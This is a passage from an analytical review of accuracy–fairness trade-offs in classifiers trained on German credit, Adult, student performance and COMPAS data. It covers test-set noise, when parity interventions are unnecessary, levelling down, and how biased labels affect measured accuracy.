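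### German credit by sex

Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the borrowers and kept 20% as test data. They ran it 30 times. The classifier was 75% accurate, five points above the majority baseline. On average it accepted 80.8% of "men" and 69.1% of "women". (These groups follow the old code list, so some of the "women" are single men.)

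The gap averaged 11.8 points in the predictions, compared with 7.5 in the labels. The classifier accepted about 77% of people, while 70% have a good label, but this does not explain the wider gap. As a share of the largest gap possible at each acceptance rate, the gap rose from 8% in the labels to 16% in the predictions.

By Theorem 2, closing this gap with random reversals would lower accuracy by

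(2 × 0.75 − 1) × 0.31 × 11.8 points ≈ 1.8 points

or 2.5 points with a fixed acceptance rate. A good method should lose less. On Adult, the estimated loss at exact parity was 2.2 to 2.9 points, when the theorem gives 3.9 for the same tree. The same proportions here would mean a loss of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

That loss is smaller than the one on Adult, but the classifier is only five points more accurate than predicting "good" for everybody. It would lose between a fifth and a quarter of that advantage, about the same share as the tree loses on Adult. Much of the difference between the two datasets may be that classifiers on German credit have less accuracy to lose.

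Chowdhry and colleagues also searched for the trade-off curve directly. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of 40 classifiers, combines and alters their weights at random, and retains those with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. After 50,000 rounds, the prediction gap along the curve ranged from zero to at most 2 points. They conclude that this dataset shows no substantial trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity.

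The evidence for this is weak because the paper does not say whether the gap in acceptance rates was measured on borrowers the algorithm had not already used. With more than 50 weights to adjust and at most 1,000 borrowers, a long search can find weights that happen to equalise acceptance rates among those borrowers, and the gap among new ones could be much wider.

The curves are also inconsistent with each other. There is one for each of six fairness measures, and all six should reach the same maximum accuracy, because each should include the most accurate classifier however unfair it is. But the curve for equal false-positive rates ends at 72% accuracy and the one for predictive parity at 77%. Unless these curves come from different data, the search missed the most accurate classifiers at least once. If it also missed them for statistical parity, they could be the accurate but unequal classifiers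 that would have revealed a trade-off.

### German credit by age

Kamiran and Calders introduced massaging in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009) and tested it on German credit. They report that massaging significantly reduced the gap in every experiment without losing too much accuracy.

The decision tree in Kamiran and Calders's later paper had a gap of 11.1 points on German credit before any intervention. If this is the gap between younger and older borrowers, and the tree was about 75% accurate, Theorem 2 gives an accuracy loss of 1.1 points, or 1.7 with a fixed acceptance rate. The gap is almost as wide as the one Chowdhry and colleagues found by sex, but younger borrowers are only 19% of the dataset, so closing it would change about 21 predictions out of 1,000, compared with 37 for sex.

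Jo and colleagues tested their small decision trees on the same age groups. They repeated the experiment on five random splits and plotted accuracy against the gap on test data, but they do not list the accuracy at each tolerance. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, was on average 6 points more accurate than a tree with two levels of branching, even after correlation removal had reduced the forest's gap.

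Six points is a lot on German credit. If the forest was about as accurate as the logistic regression above, the small tree was hardly better than the 70% baseline. A classifier that close to the baseline has almost no accuracy to lose, so a flat trade-off curve for such trees would be weak evidence of how much accuracy a stronger classifier loses.

On German credit, trees with one, two and three levels had similar results, although those with three levels should have been more accurate. Jo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the solver reaching the three-hour limit in every run without proving that it had found the best tree.

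Their comparison also does not properly test separate thresholds for each group. They included a method that adjusts thresholds after training, but it left gaps of roughly 60 to 90 points, so they dropped it from the plots. Such a method should bring the gap close to zero, so a mistake in the set-up seems more likely than a real failure of the method.

The choice of method can affect accuracy more than parity does. At the same tolerance, the optimal trees were on average 1.6 to 2.8 points more accurate than three versions of the step-by-step tree method from 2010, across German credit, Adult and COMPAS. That gap is larger than the one point or so of accuracy probably lost to parity by age on German credit.

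### Student performance

Legast and colleagues chose the Portuguese file because it is the larger of the two student performance files. As on Adult, they used Celis and colleagues' algorithm, raised τ, the required ratio of acceptance rates, from 0 (no constraint) to 1 (exact parity), and averaged the results over ten folds.

The unconstrained classifier was already close to parity between boys and girls, and no constrained classifier came closer. This is unsurprising because the ratio of the pass rates in the labels is 0.93, so a perfect classifier would satisfy every setting up to τ = 0.9.

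The comparison by age, between pupils aged 18 or over and younger ones, came out differently. Legast and colleagues found a significant gap without the constraint, and the gap disappeared at the weakest setting. (They then describe the same gap as very low before mitigation, but there they probably meant equalized odds.)

The constraint probably did not close the age gap. At τ = 0.1, if the classifier predicts a pass for 90% of younger pupils, it needs to predict one for only 9% of older pupils. About 85% of the pupils in this file pass, so almost any reasonable classifier would already meet that requirement. Switching the method on probably changed the classifier in some other way. The results on Adult fit this explanation, since accuracy there also dropped at the weakest setting and then hardly changed. On COMPAS, the gap between the groups grew as τ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, although a tighter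 constraint should shrink it.

Legast and colleagues plot accuracy for the student data but do not discuss it, so their experiment gives no figure for the loss. They also do not say whether the classifier could use G1 and G2, the grades from earlier in the same year. The answer affects how much accuracy there is to lose:

- With G2 among the inputs, a classifier comes close to a perfect one. Parity would then lower accuracy by up to 2.4 points in Portuguese and 3.1 in mathematics.
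- Without the earlier grades, a classifier for Portuguese can hardly beat the baseline of 84.6%, so it will tend to predict a pass for nearly everybody. The gap and the loss would both be small.
- A mathematics classifier without them might be 70% accurate. If its gap matched the label gap, Theorem 2 would give a loss of about 1.2 points, or five pupils.

The near-parity between boys and girls is consistent with a classifier that passes almost everybody. But the labels have a gap of 5.7 points, and a gap of that size would also look small on a plot whose scale runs from −0.4 to 1, so we can't tell from the result which inputs the classifier had.

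Legast and colleagues found larger differences between boys and girls on equalized odds than on statistical parity, and the constraint did little to reduce them. This may be partly because so few pupils failed. Equalized odds compares predictions for pupils who actually failed, and the Portuguese file has only 50 girls and 50 boys who did. Each fold has about five of each, so changing one prediction shifts a group's rate by about 20 percentage points.

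### How far a test set can be wrong

Many researchers keep about 30% of a dataset for testing. The table shows how precisely, in percentage points, a test set of that size measures the gap and the accuracy. The accuracy figures assume a classifier that is right 85% of the time on Adult and Portuguese, 75% on German credit and 70% on mathematics.

| Dataset | Groups | Label gap | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of accuracy | Loss for a perfect classifier at parity |
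|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women, men | 19.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| German credit | "Women", "men" | 7.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| German credit | 25 and under, older | 14.9 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Student, mathematics | Girls, boys | 6.6 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Student, Portuguese | Girls, boys | 5.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

On the German credit and student performance data, the accuracy that a perfect classifier loses under statistical parity is about as large as the standard error of accuracy, and real classifiers usually lose less. On Adult, both the gap and the accuracy loss are many times larger than the noise.

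Random splits of one file vary slightly less than the table suggests, because the training and test sets divide a fixed group of people. For a 30% test set, the standard error is multiplied by √0.7, or 0.84. Even with this correction, the group that is behind in the full file will be ahead in the test set labels in about one split in sixteen on German credit by sex, one in ten on Portuguese and nearly one in five on mathematics. In about one mathematics split in thirty, boys will be ahead by 20 points or more, three times the gap in the full file.

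The 30 runs by Chowdhry and colleagues allow a check on this kind of calculation. Each test set had 200 people, about 62 of them "women". At the acceptance rates they report, chance differences in who ends up in the test set should give the gap a standard deviation of 6.0 points, and they measured 6.3. Nearly all the variation between runs could therefore come from the choice of test borrowers rather than from differences between the trained classifiers. A single run could easily have produced a gap of 5 points, or of 18.

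The loss of accuracy is the difference in accuracy between two classifiers, and it is less noisy if both are tested on the same people. The noise then depends on the number of predictions, d, that differ between them. Some of these changes correct mistakes and others introduce them, and the standard error of the net change is about √d predictions.

If retraining under a parity constraint changes one prediction in ten, it changes 30 predictions in a test set of 300 borrowers, and the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 5.5 predictions, or 1.8 percentage points. If the true loss is one point, accuracy will appear to stay the same or rise in more than a quarter of such tests. A trade-off curve with ten points would go up and down by chance. On the full Adult dataset, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.14 points, so the loss of 1.75 points that Kamiran and Calders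 measured is more than 12 standard errors from zero.

### Averages that turn noise into a gap

Many studies average the absolute gap over several splits, which overstates the gap when it is small. If one split favours men by 6 points and the next favours women by 6, the signed average is zero but the average absolute gap is 6. When the true gap is zero and the standard error is σ, the average absolute gap is about 0.8σ, however many splits the researcher uses.

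Chowdhry and colleagues appear to have averaged absolute differences, which makes the average gap larger when some runs favour "men" and others favour "women". They report an average difference in false-positive rates of 17.8 points, but the averages for the two groups differ by 11.7. Their average gap in acceptance rates is affected much less, because the gap was large enough to favour "men" in nearly every run.

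The same problem affects Jo and colleagues' finding that no other method consistently reached gaps below 5 points on German credit. Their test sets had 250 borrowers, of whom only about 48 were 25 or under, so changing the prediction for one young borrower moves the gap by about 2 points. Even a classifier with a true acceptance rate of 80% in both age groups would show an average absolute gap of about 5 points on test sets this small. Some of the competing methods may therefore have been closer to parity than they looked.

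The small trees had gaps below 5 points on test sets of the same size, so noise does not always push the measured gap above that level. But noise is smaller for a classifier that accepts nearly everybody. If it accepted 95% of each group, the average absolute gap from noise alone would be just under 3 points. A tree that barely improves on the majority baseline may well accept that many people, so its low gap could partly be a side effect of low accuracy.

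### What repeated splits would settle

The simplest remedy for an unlucky split is to use many different splits. The code in a German credit tutorial for the 2018 Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAT) Conference divides the borrowers into five folds and repeats this 20 times with different divisions. The stated purpose is to better estimate both performance and fairness.

One of the tutorial's two protected attributes is whether the borrower is a foreign worker, and the smaller group has fewer than 50 of the 1,000 borrowers. A fold of 200 people would usually include fewer than ten of them, so changing a single prediction could move the group's acceptance rate by more than 10 points. Conclusions about this attribute should therefore draw on more than one fold.

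In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019), Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared several methods over different random splits and found that the results tended to be sensitive to the split. The ranking of two methods that differ by a point or two on one split of German credit may therefore reverse on another.

Repeating the split makes the result less dependent on any one split, but it adds no information about borrowers in general. Chowdhry and colleagues applied a t-test to their 30 runs and obtained a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the difference in acceptance rates. The test treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same 1,000 borrowers. Using 300 runs would have made the p-value even smaller with the same borrowers.

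The standard error of the gap, calculated from the number of borrowers, is at least 3.0 points. With a standard error of 3.0 points, the 11.8-point gap is 3.9 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 1 in 10,000. That is still strong evidence of a gap between the two sets of borrowers, but much weaker than the t-test suggests.

Confidence intervals for the loss of accuracy should likewise reflect the number of people. If each person appears in the test data once and a tenth of the predictions change, a 95% interval would extend about 2.0 points either way on German credit, 2.5 on Portuguese and 3.2 on mathematics. Such an experiment could rule out a loss of five points but could not distinguish a loss of one point from none. On mathematics, the margin on each side would exceed the entire loss for a perfect classifier. Detecting a loss of one point at two standard errors would take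 about 4,000 people.

An experiment that changed fewer predictions could detect smaller losses. A researcher could keep one classifier and adjust each group's threshold until the acceptance rates are equal, instead of retraining. On German credit by sex, this could close the 11.8-point gap by changing about 37 predictions instead of 100. The standard error of the loss would fall from 1.0 point to about 0.6, so a true loss of 1.3 points would be just large enough to detect.

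## When is a fairness intervention unnecessary?

A fairness intervention is strictly unnecessary when the classifier already keeps the prediction gap between groups within the tolerance, because the constraint then changes nothing. Researchers also consider it unnecessary when chance could account for the gap, when legitimate differences between the groups explain it, or when it disappears when averaged over many trained models. The same dataset can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The gap on Adult is too wide and too certain for most of them to apply. The German credit and student performance datasets often include too few people to tell whether they apply.

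### When the constraint is slack

Training under a parity constraint means minimising the training loss subject to

prediction gap ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. The solution comes with a price λ, the accuracy lost per point of gap removed, and it satisfies

λ × (ε − prediction gap) = 0

If the unconstrained classifier's gap is below the tolerance ε, the constraint has no effect and its multiplier λ is zero. The constraint starts to bind when the designer lowers ε to the unconstrained gap. λ can be nonzero only if the constrained classifier's gap equals ε.

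Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, looked for the point where a minimum ratio between groups' acceptance rates begins to bind. They used two datasets, Adult and Law School, which records whether US law students passed the bar exam. As they raised the minimum from 0 towards 1, it began to bind between 0.3 and 0.4 for men and women in Adult, and between 0.7 and 0.8 for two racial groups in Law School.

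These points match the ratios in the labels, which are 0.36 and 0.78. But the label gap is about 20 points in both datasets (31% against 11% on Adult, 92% against 72% on Law School). If the required ratio is 0.75, Law School needs no intervention, but Adult does. If the rule instead allows a difference of at most 10 points, a classifier that reproduced the labels would need an intervention on both.

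The labels are only a rough guide to where a constraint binds. On German credit by sex, the statistical parity ratio is 0.90 in the labels but 0.86 in the predictions of Chowdhry and colleagues' logistic regression. A perfect classifier would therefore meet a required ratio of 0.88 without intervention, but their model would not.

Like the covariance constraint, other proxies can be slack when the real constraint is not. Khatti and colleagues first replaced yes-or-no decisions with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, but the ratio they achieved fell well short of the one they required. When they made the curve 50 times steeper, the two ratios were close.

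### When the gap could be zero

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. In the mathematics file, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in pass rates runs from 2.6 points in favour of girls to 15.9 in favour of boys. Even if the pass rates had been identical, the interval would have extended about 9 points either way, so no result from this file could show that the underlying gap is below 9 points.

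Showing that a gap is below 5 points takes about 1,300 people in the test data, assuming two groups of equal size, acceptance rates near 70% and an observed gap of almost exactly zero. A finding of "no significant difference" in a test set of 120 pupils is therefore hardly any evidence of parity.

Legast and colleagues conclude that the student data show little or no bias by sex on the most common measures, which makes the dataset less interesting for fairness research. This reasonably describes their classifiers on the Portuguese file, but it would be wrong to conclude that boys and girls in general do equally well, because the interval for the label gap in that file runs from 0 to 11.5 points in favour of girls.

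### When legitimate differences explain the gap

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, argue that a designer should remove only the part of a gap that acceptable reasons do not explain. They illustrate this with an imaginary university that has two programmes and receives 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
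|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Acceptance rate, equal treatment | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate, biased treatment | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Under equal treatment, the university accepts 24% of the women and 36% of the men. The whole 12-point gap arises because most women apply to the more competitive programme. Under biased treatment, the rates are 19% and 41%, a gap of 22 points. To find how much of this the choice of programme explains, Žliobaitė and colleagues calculate

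explained gap = sum over programmes of (share of men applying − share of women applying) × fair acceptance rate

They take the fair rate in each programme to be the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained gap is then −0.6 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 12 points, and the other 10 points are unexplained.

The result depends on what counts as the fair rate. The overall acceptance rates in the biased case are 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Using these as the fair rates would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because it would treat part of the bias as high standards. Most applicants to medicine are women, so the bias against women lowers that programme's overall rate.

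Enforcing statistical parity when men and women are already treated equally would create a new inequality. Suppose the university raised women's acceptance rate by 6 points in each programme and lowered men's by 6. Both groups would have an overall acceptance rate of 30%, but a woman would have a 12-point advantage over a man applying to the same programme. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination.

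Parity can also hide unequal treatment. If the biased acceptance rates stay the same but 25% of women and 75% of men apply to medicine, the university accepts exactly 30% of each group. Any parity constraint is then already satisfied, although women's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points lower than men's in both programmes.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 resemble the example with equal treatment. The university admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. As Žliobaitė and colleagues recount, a comparison within departments showed a small but significant bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

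On Adult, whether an intervention is needed depends on which attributes one accepts as reasons for the income gap between men and women. Women in the dataset work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, and Žliobaitė and colleagues found that hours and age each explain some of the gap. Family relationship explains much more, but it is almost another record of sex. They leave the choice of acceptable attributes to the law or to experts in the field, because it cannot be calculated.

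They also changed massaging and preferential sampling to remove only the unexplained part of the gap. On Adult, this brought the unexplained gap to nearly zero in most cases, while the original methods overcorrected when the explanation was marital status, hours or age. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points.

The method assumes that the explanatory attribute is free of bias. If the university had made medicine harder to enter because women apply to it, the choice of programme would no longer be an unbiased explanation. Past failures are a more plausible reason for the age gap among the Portuguese pupils, though one could still ask why those pupils failed.

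### When the gap belongs to one trained model

Two classifiers trained on slightly different samples can disagree about the same person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often. They drew 101 random resamples of the training data, trained a model on each, and applied all of them to the same test data. They repeated this for ten splits into training and test data. For each person they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree:

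self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

where B is the number of models and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers predicting each label. It equals 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. For random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of the test cases were close to 0.5, so the prediction for those defendants depended almost entirely on which model one happened to train.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning that fewer than about 86 of the 101 models agreed. After allowing for this arbitrariness, they conclude that most common datasets, with the exception of Adult, are "close-to-fair" before any fairness intervention.

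That conclusion is about error rates. Their appendix also lists the share of each group that receives each prediction, and the gaps between those shares do not disappear. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, between men and women on Adult and between white and non-white defendants on COMPAS. The last column is for votes among models that were already ensembles, which withheld far fewer predictions.

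| Dataset and classifier | Average single model | Vote among single models | Vote among ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 18.3 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| Adult, decision tree | 20.3 | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| Adult, random forest | 20.0 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 14.5 | 18.7 | 15.6 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | 10.1 | 22.9 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.0 | 24.3 | 18.6 |

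Averaging hardly changed the gap on Adult and widened it on COMPAS. A likely reason is that noise in a single model brings the two groups' rates closer together, and averaging removes the noise but not the difference in the labels.

Even the finding about error rates is weaker than it looks. In the tables, each group's false-positive and false-negative figures add up to its total error rate, so both must be shares of the whole group. A false-positive rate is usually a share of the people whose true label is negative, and Cooper and colleagues define it that way too.

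The other figures in the tables let us calculate error rates separately for people who reoffended and people who did not. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average model predicted that 45.3% of non-white defendants would reoffend. False positives made up 14.7% of the group and missed reoffenders made up 18.3%, so 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3 = 48.9% did reoffend and 51.1% did not. The false-positive rate is therefore 14.7 / 51.1, or 29%, compared with 21% for white defendants. The average model missed 37% of non-white reoffenders and 53% of white reoffenders. These gaps of 8 and 16 points are much larger than the gaps of about 2 points in the tables, and voting among ensembles leaves them at about 7 and 18 points.

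Cooper and colleagues' warning about relying on a single model still holds. Among 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, one had a total error rate 9 percentage points higher for non-white defendants, and another's was 7 points higher for white defendants. Averaged over all the forests, the two groups' error rates were only a point apart. A researcher who tested one forest could have reported bias in either direction. But when a court or bank uses one model, people face that model's gap in error rates, not the average gap of the models it might have trained.

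### A decision procedure

These distinctions suggest an order of work:

1. Choose the protected attribute and the tolerance before looking at the results.
2. Estimate the prediction gap on people who were not in the training data, with a 95% interval.
3. If the whole interval is within the tolerance, no intervention is needed for this criterion. If the whole interval is outside it, check how much of the gap accepted reasons explain, and consider an intervention for the rest.
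4. If the tolerance falls inside the interval, the data do not settle the question. Collect more data, or decide by comparing the harm of the two possible mistakes.

The table applies this to a perfect classifier, whose prediction gap equals the label gap. "Over" means the gap exceeds the tolerance, before allowing for any legitimate explanation.

| Dataset | Groups | 95% interval for the gap | Tolerance 5 points | Tolerance 10 points | Tolerance 15 points | Tolerance 20 points |
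|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women, men | 18.8 to 20.1 | Over | Over | Over | Undecided |
| German credit | "Women", "men" | 1.2 to 13.8 | Undecided | Undecided | Within | Within |
| German credit | 25 and under, older | 7.3 to 22.6 | Over | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Student, mathematics | Girls, boys | −2.6 to 15.9 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Within |
| Student, Portuguese | Boys, girls | 0.0 to 11.5 | Undecided | Undecided | Within | Within |

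At a tolerance of 5 points, German credit fails by age, and the result by sex is inconclusive. At 15 points it passes by sex, and the result by age is inconclusive. In the student data, Portuguese passes at 15 points but mathematics does not. The two subjects would need opposite interventions, in favour of girls in mathematics and boys in Portuguese. None of the smaller datasets passes at 5 or 10 points, so the data do not support a claim that they need no intervention at those tolerances.

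A real classifier can get a different verdict from a perfect one. On German credit, Chowdhry and colleagues' logistic regression had a gap of 11.8 points by sex, with an interval of roughly 6 to 18 points. At a tolerance of 5 points, this changes the verdict from undecided to over the limit. On the corrected version of the file, Cooper and colleagues' classifiers predicted "good" more often for women than for men, by 0.3 to 8.8 points on average. Both results are weak evidence about the sexes, because neither version of the file fully separates men from women.

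### What parity on one measure leaves open

If a classifier already meets a parity constraint, an intervention is unnecessary only for that criterion, the two groups compared and the threshold used. Legast and colleagues' classifiers, for example, were near statistical parity between boys and girls but further from equalized odds. A gap between groups can also appear when a bank that approved nearly everybody adopts a stricter threshold.

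Parity between two groups also does not guarantee parity within their subgroups. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proves that a classifier with fixed yes-or-no decisions cannot be at parity within every possible subgroup unless it gives almost everyone the same prediction or people's other attributes contain no information about the protected one.

For a contrived example, suppose one subgroup contains the accepted men and the rejected women, and another contains everybody else. The gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is 100 points in each subgroup, in opposite directions, whatever the overall rates are. Nobody would object to a classifier because of subgroups like these, so the designer has to name the subgroups that matter, such as older women, in advance. Each will have fewer people than the whole group, so the interval for its gap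 will usually be wider.

A finding that no intervention is needed may also not hold for later applicants. German credit contains loans from the 1970s, and a classifier's parity gap could be within the tolerance for those borrowers but exceed it for today's applicants, even if its rules stayed the same. Parity in the predictions also does not show that the labels were fair.

### The harm of intervening anyway

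The main reason to be wary of a fairness intervention made only as a precaution is that designers often reach equality partly by "levelling down" (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*). This means making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can reclassify the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point further false alarms become unacceptable, although a gap remains. The hospital could close it by reclassifying some white patients as "low risk", but then more white patients would have undetected cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

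The usual methods tend to lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate somewhat, because they lose the least accuracy by changing uncertain predictions in both groups. Raising only the disadvantaged group's rate would mean overturning more confident predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the reductions method on Adult with a standard software package, and it raised women's acceptance rate and lowered men's. They leave open whether this was genuine levelling down, because the gap between groups, as usually reported, does not show whether the men's losses were necessary.

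On Adult the men's losses can be small, as in Žliobaitė's massaging experiment. The losses are clearer in the mathematics file, where boys are the smaller group and have the higher pass rate. The most accurate way for a perfect classifier to reach parity there is to predict failure for about 12 boys who passed and leave every girl's prediction unchanged.

Philosophers have long called this problem the levelling-down objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself even if it benefits nobody. For example, abolishing public housing would make its distribution equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that few people hold this view but that fairness methods follow it by default. They propose setting minimum rates for each group instead, so the designer improves outcomes for the group below the minimum and has no reason to worsen them for the other.

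Their objection is weaker when places are scarce. If a bank can make only 700 loans, a loan denied to an applicant from one group can go to an applicant from the other. The objection is strongest for a diagnosis or a pass mark, which one person can receive without taking it from someone else.

The argument for intervening as a precaution is that the gap may be serious even when the result is undecided. On German credit, a bank that tolerates a gap of 10 points between age groups cannot rule out one of more than 20, and removing the gap would probably lower accuracy by only about one point. Young borrowers would bear the risk while the bank waited for more data.

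But intervening as a precaution can create unfairness. If boys and girls are equally likely to pass mathematics, and the 6.6-point gap is due to chance, adjusting the predictions by 6.6 points would disadvantage future boys by about that much. More approvals also do not always help the people who receive them. Alabdulmohsin cites research in which controlling bias harmed the protected group over time, for example because wrong decisions damaged people's credit histories.

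Intervening as a precaution is most reasonable when a favourable prediction costs little to grant, a wrong refusal is serious, and the designer can raise one group's rate without lowering the other's. An extra medical check fits this description better than a loan does. For the pupils, the case for precaution depends on how the school uses the prediction. If it offers extra lessons to pupils who are predicted to fail, wrongly predicting a pass, the favourable outcome in these experiments, would deprive a struggling pupil of help.

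## Is accuracy the right measure when the labels may be biased?

Accuracy against the recorded labels is the right measure if those labels are correct. If a biased person or process produced them, correcting the bias lowers a classifier's measured accuracy. Its true accuracy may have fallen by less than the measured loss, or even risen. This concern applies most to the student performance data, because the labels are grades that teachers gave. Adult records incomes and German credit records loan repayments, so the gaps between groups there probably owe more to unequal circumstances than to wrong labels.

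### How a loss can become a gain

Among the ten job applicants, a rule that rejects those who applied for education jobs matches nine of the recorded decisions. A rule that accepts only natives achieves parity but matches eight, so parity appears to lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

Now suppose the employer got some of these decisions wrong. The two rules make the same predictions as before, but their accuracy depends on whose labels were wrong.

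| Wrong labels | Education rule | Natives rule | Effect of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| The native woman who applied for an education job | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| One of the non-native women who applied for an education job | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| The native woman, and the non-native man who was hired | 70% | 100% | +30 points |

A wrong label matters to the comparison only if the two rules disagree about that person. Let c be the number of wrongly labelled people whom the fair classifier gets right and the unconstrained one gets wrong, and let w be the number for whom it is the other way round. With n people in total,

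true change in accuracy = recorded change in accuracy + 2 × (c − w) / n

This gives a break-even point for any measured loss. On Adult, preferential sampling led Kamiran and Calders's decision tree to make about 850 more mistakes. The loss would disappear if about 430 of the people whose predictions changed had wrong labels and correct new predictions. That is at most a fifth of the changed predictions, since the method changed at least 2,100. On German credit, where parity probably lowers accuracy by about one point, five wrongly labelled borrowers would be enough.

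### Why score against the recorded labels anyway?

Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable" if the labels come from a biased process. They still insist on it because any alternative needs an assumption about who was mislabelled, which would favour algorithms built on the same assumption. The last row of the table is an example. Massaging changes exactly those two labels, so a researcher who corrected the test labels in the same way would find that massaging worked very well, whether or not the employer had made those two mistakes.

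Kamiran and Calders also describe a case in which the labels are correct and accuracy is the right measure. Some borrowers who lose their jobs can rely on their families to help with the mortgage, but a bank can hardly observe this. If such help is less common in one ethnic group, people in that group will default more often, and the records will correctly show this. A bank could predict defaults better by using ethnicity as a stand-in for family support, but Kamiran and Calders call this ethically and legally unacceptable. Parity would cost the bank money here, and correcting the labels could not remove that loss because they are already accurate.

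### If the groups are equal and the labels are not

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), object that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to design fair classifiers, then forget about the bias when they evaluate those classifiers. Their argument about statistical parity assumes that the true labels are independent of the protected attribute, so any gap between groups in the recorded labels comes from bias. Under this assumption, a classifier that predicts positive outcomes at different rates for different groups must make errors on at least one of them.

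Nobody has the true labels for a real dataset, so researchers have simulated them. In one experiment, they treated the reoffending labels in COMPAS as the truth, selected test cases so that the groups had equal reoffending rates, and added biased labels at random. They trained an ordinary classifier and three fair ones on the biased labels and averaged the results over ten random splits. The fair classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores than the ordinary one on the biased labels, but they had higher scores on the true labels, by a margin that grew with the amount of bias.

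The result depends on the assumption of equal groups. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between groups in COMPAS, the fair classifiers were at first less accurate, even on the true labels, and became more accurate only once the added bias was large enough. They admit that the argument can look circular, since they assume that the true labels satisfy parity and then find that parity helps. They reply that random guessing also satisfies parity, so a fair classifier need not be accurate. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers found the experiments lacking but accepted the paper for its ideas.

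In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a related result, mainly for equal opportunity. They also assume that the groups are truly equal, meaning that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each and errs at the same rate on each. In their model, bias affects only the disadvantaged group, where some people with positive labels are dropped from the data or relabeled as negative at random, regardless of their other attributes.

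Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job. Half of each group is qualified, and the applicants' attributes perfectly identify who is qualified. A biased recruiter marks 30 of the 50 qualified women, chosen at random, as unqualified. Most qualified women now have negative labels, so the most accurate classifier on these records rejects every woman. Equal opportunity prevents this because a classifier that rejected all the women would also have to reject all the men, which would add 100 mistakes. The most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity accepts the qualified people in both groups, which is the correct rule.

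Blum and Stangl show that equal opportunity recovers the correct rule, no matter how many labels the recruiter changes, if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below 25%. Adult would meet both conditions, since women make up 33.2% of the data and error rates are around 15%. But the theorem also requires that men and women would have equal rates of high income without bias, which nobody can check from the data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution in which the most accurate classifier is fair and robust.

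Blum and Stangl say that the argument does not extend to statistical parity, but their worked counterexample covers only the case where people are missing from the records. If 25 of the 50 qualified women never appear, only a third of the remaining 75 women are qualified. The correct rule would then accept half of the men and a third of the women in the records, so a parity constraint on these records rules it out.

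Changed labels are different, because everybody is still in the data. The correct rule accepts half of the men and half of the women, whatever the recruiter wrote down, so it satisfies parity. Repeating Blum and Stangl's calculation for parity gives the same condition as for equal opportunity:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η the best classifier's error rate and ν the share of that group's positive labels that the bias changes. In the example, r is 1/3, η is 0 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.6 and parity recovers the correct rule. Under their assumptions, then, parity can correct changed labels but not missing people.

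The assumption that the recruiter's mistakes are random is just as important. Suppose instead that the 30 women wrongly rejected are the qualified women who took a career break. An unconstrained classifier learns to reject women with a career break and accepts the other 20 qualified women. Parity requires accepting 30 more women, but the remaining 80 all have negative labels, so the classifier has no basis in the records for preferring the qualified ones. The table's figures are based on the assumption that it picks 30 of the 80 at random.

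| Mislabelled women | Classifier | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random | Unconstrained | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| 30 at random | With parity | 90.0% | 100% |
| 30 with a career break | Unconstrained | 100% | 90.0% |
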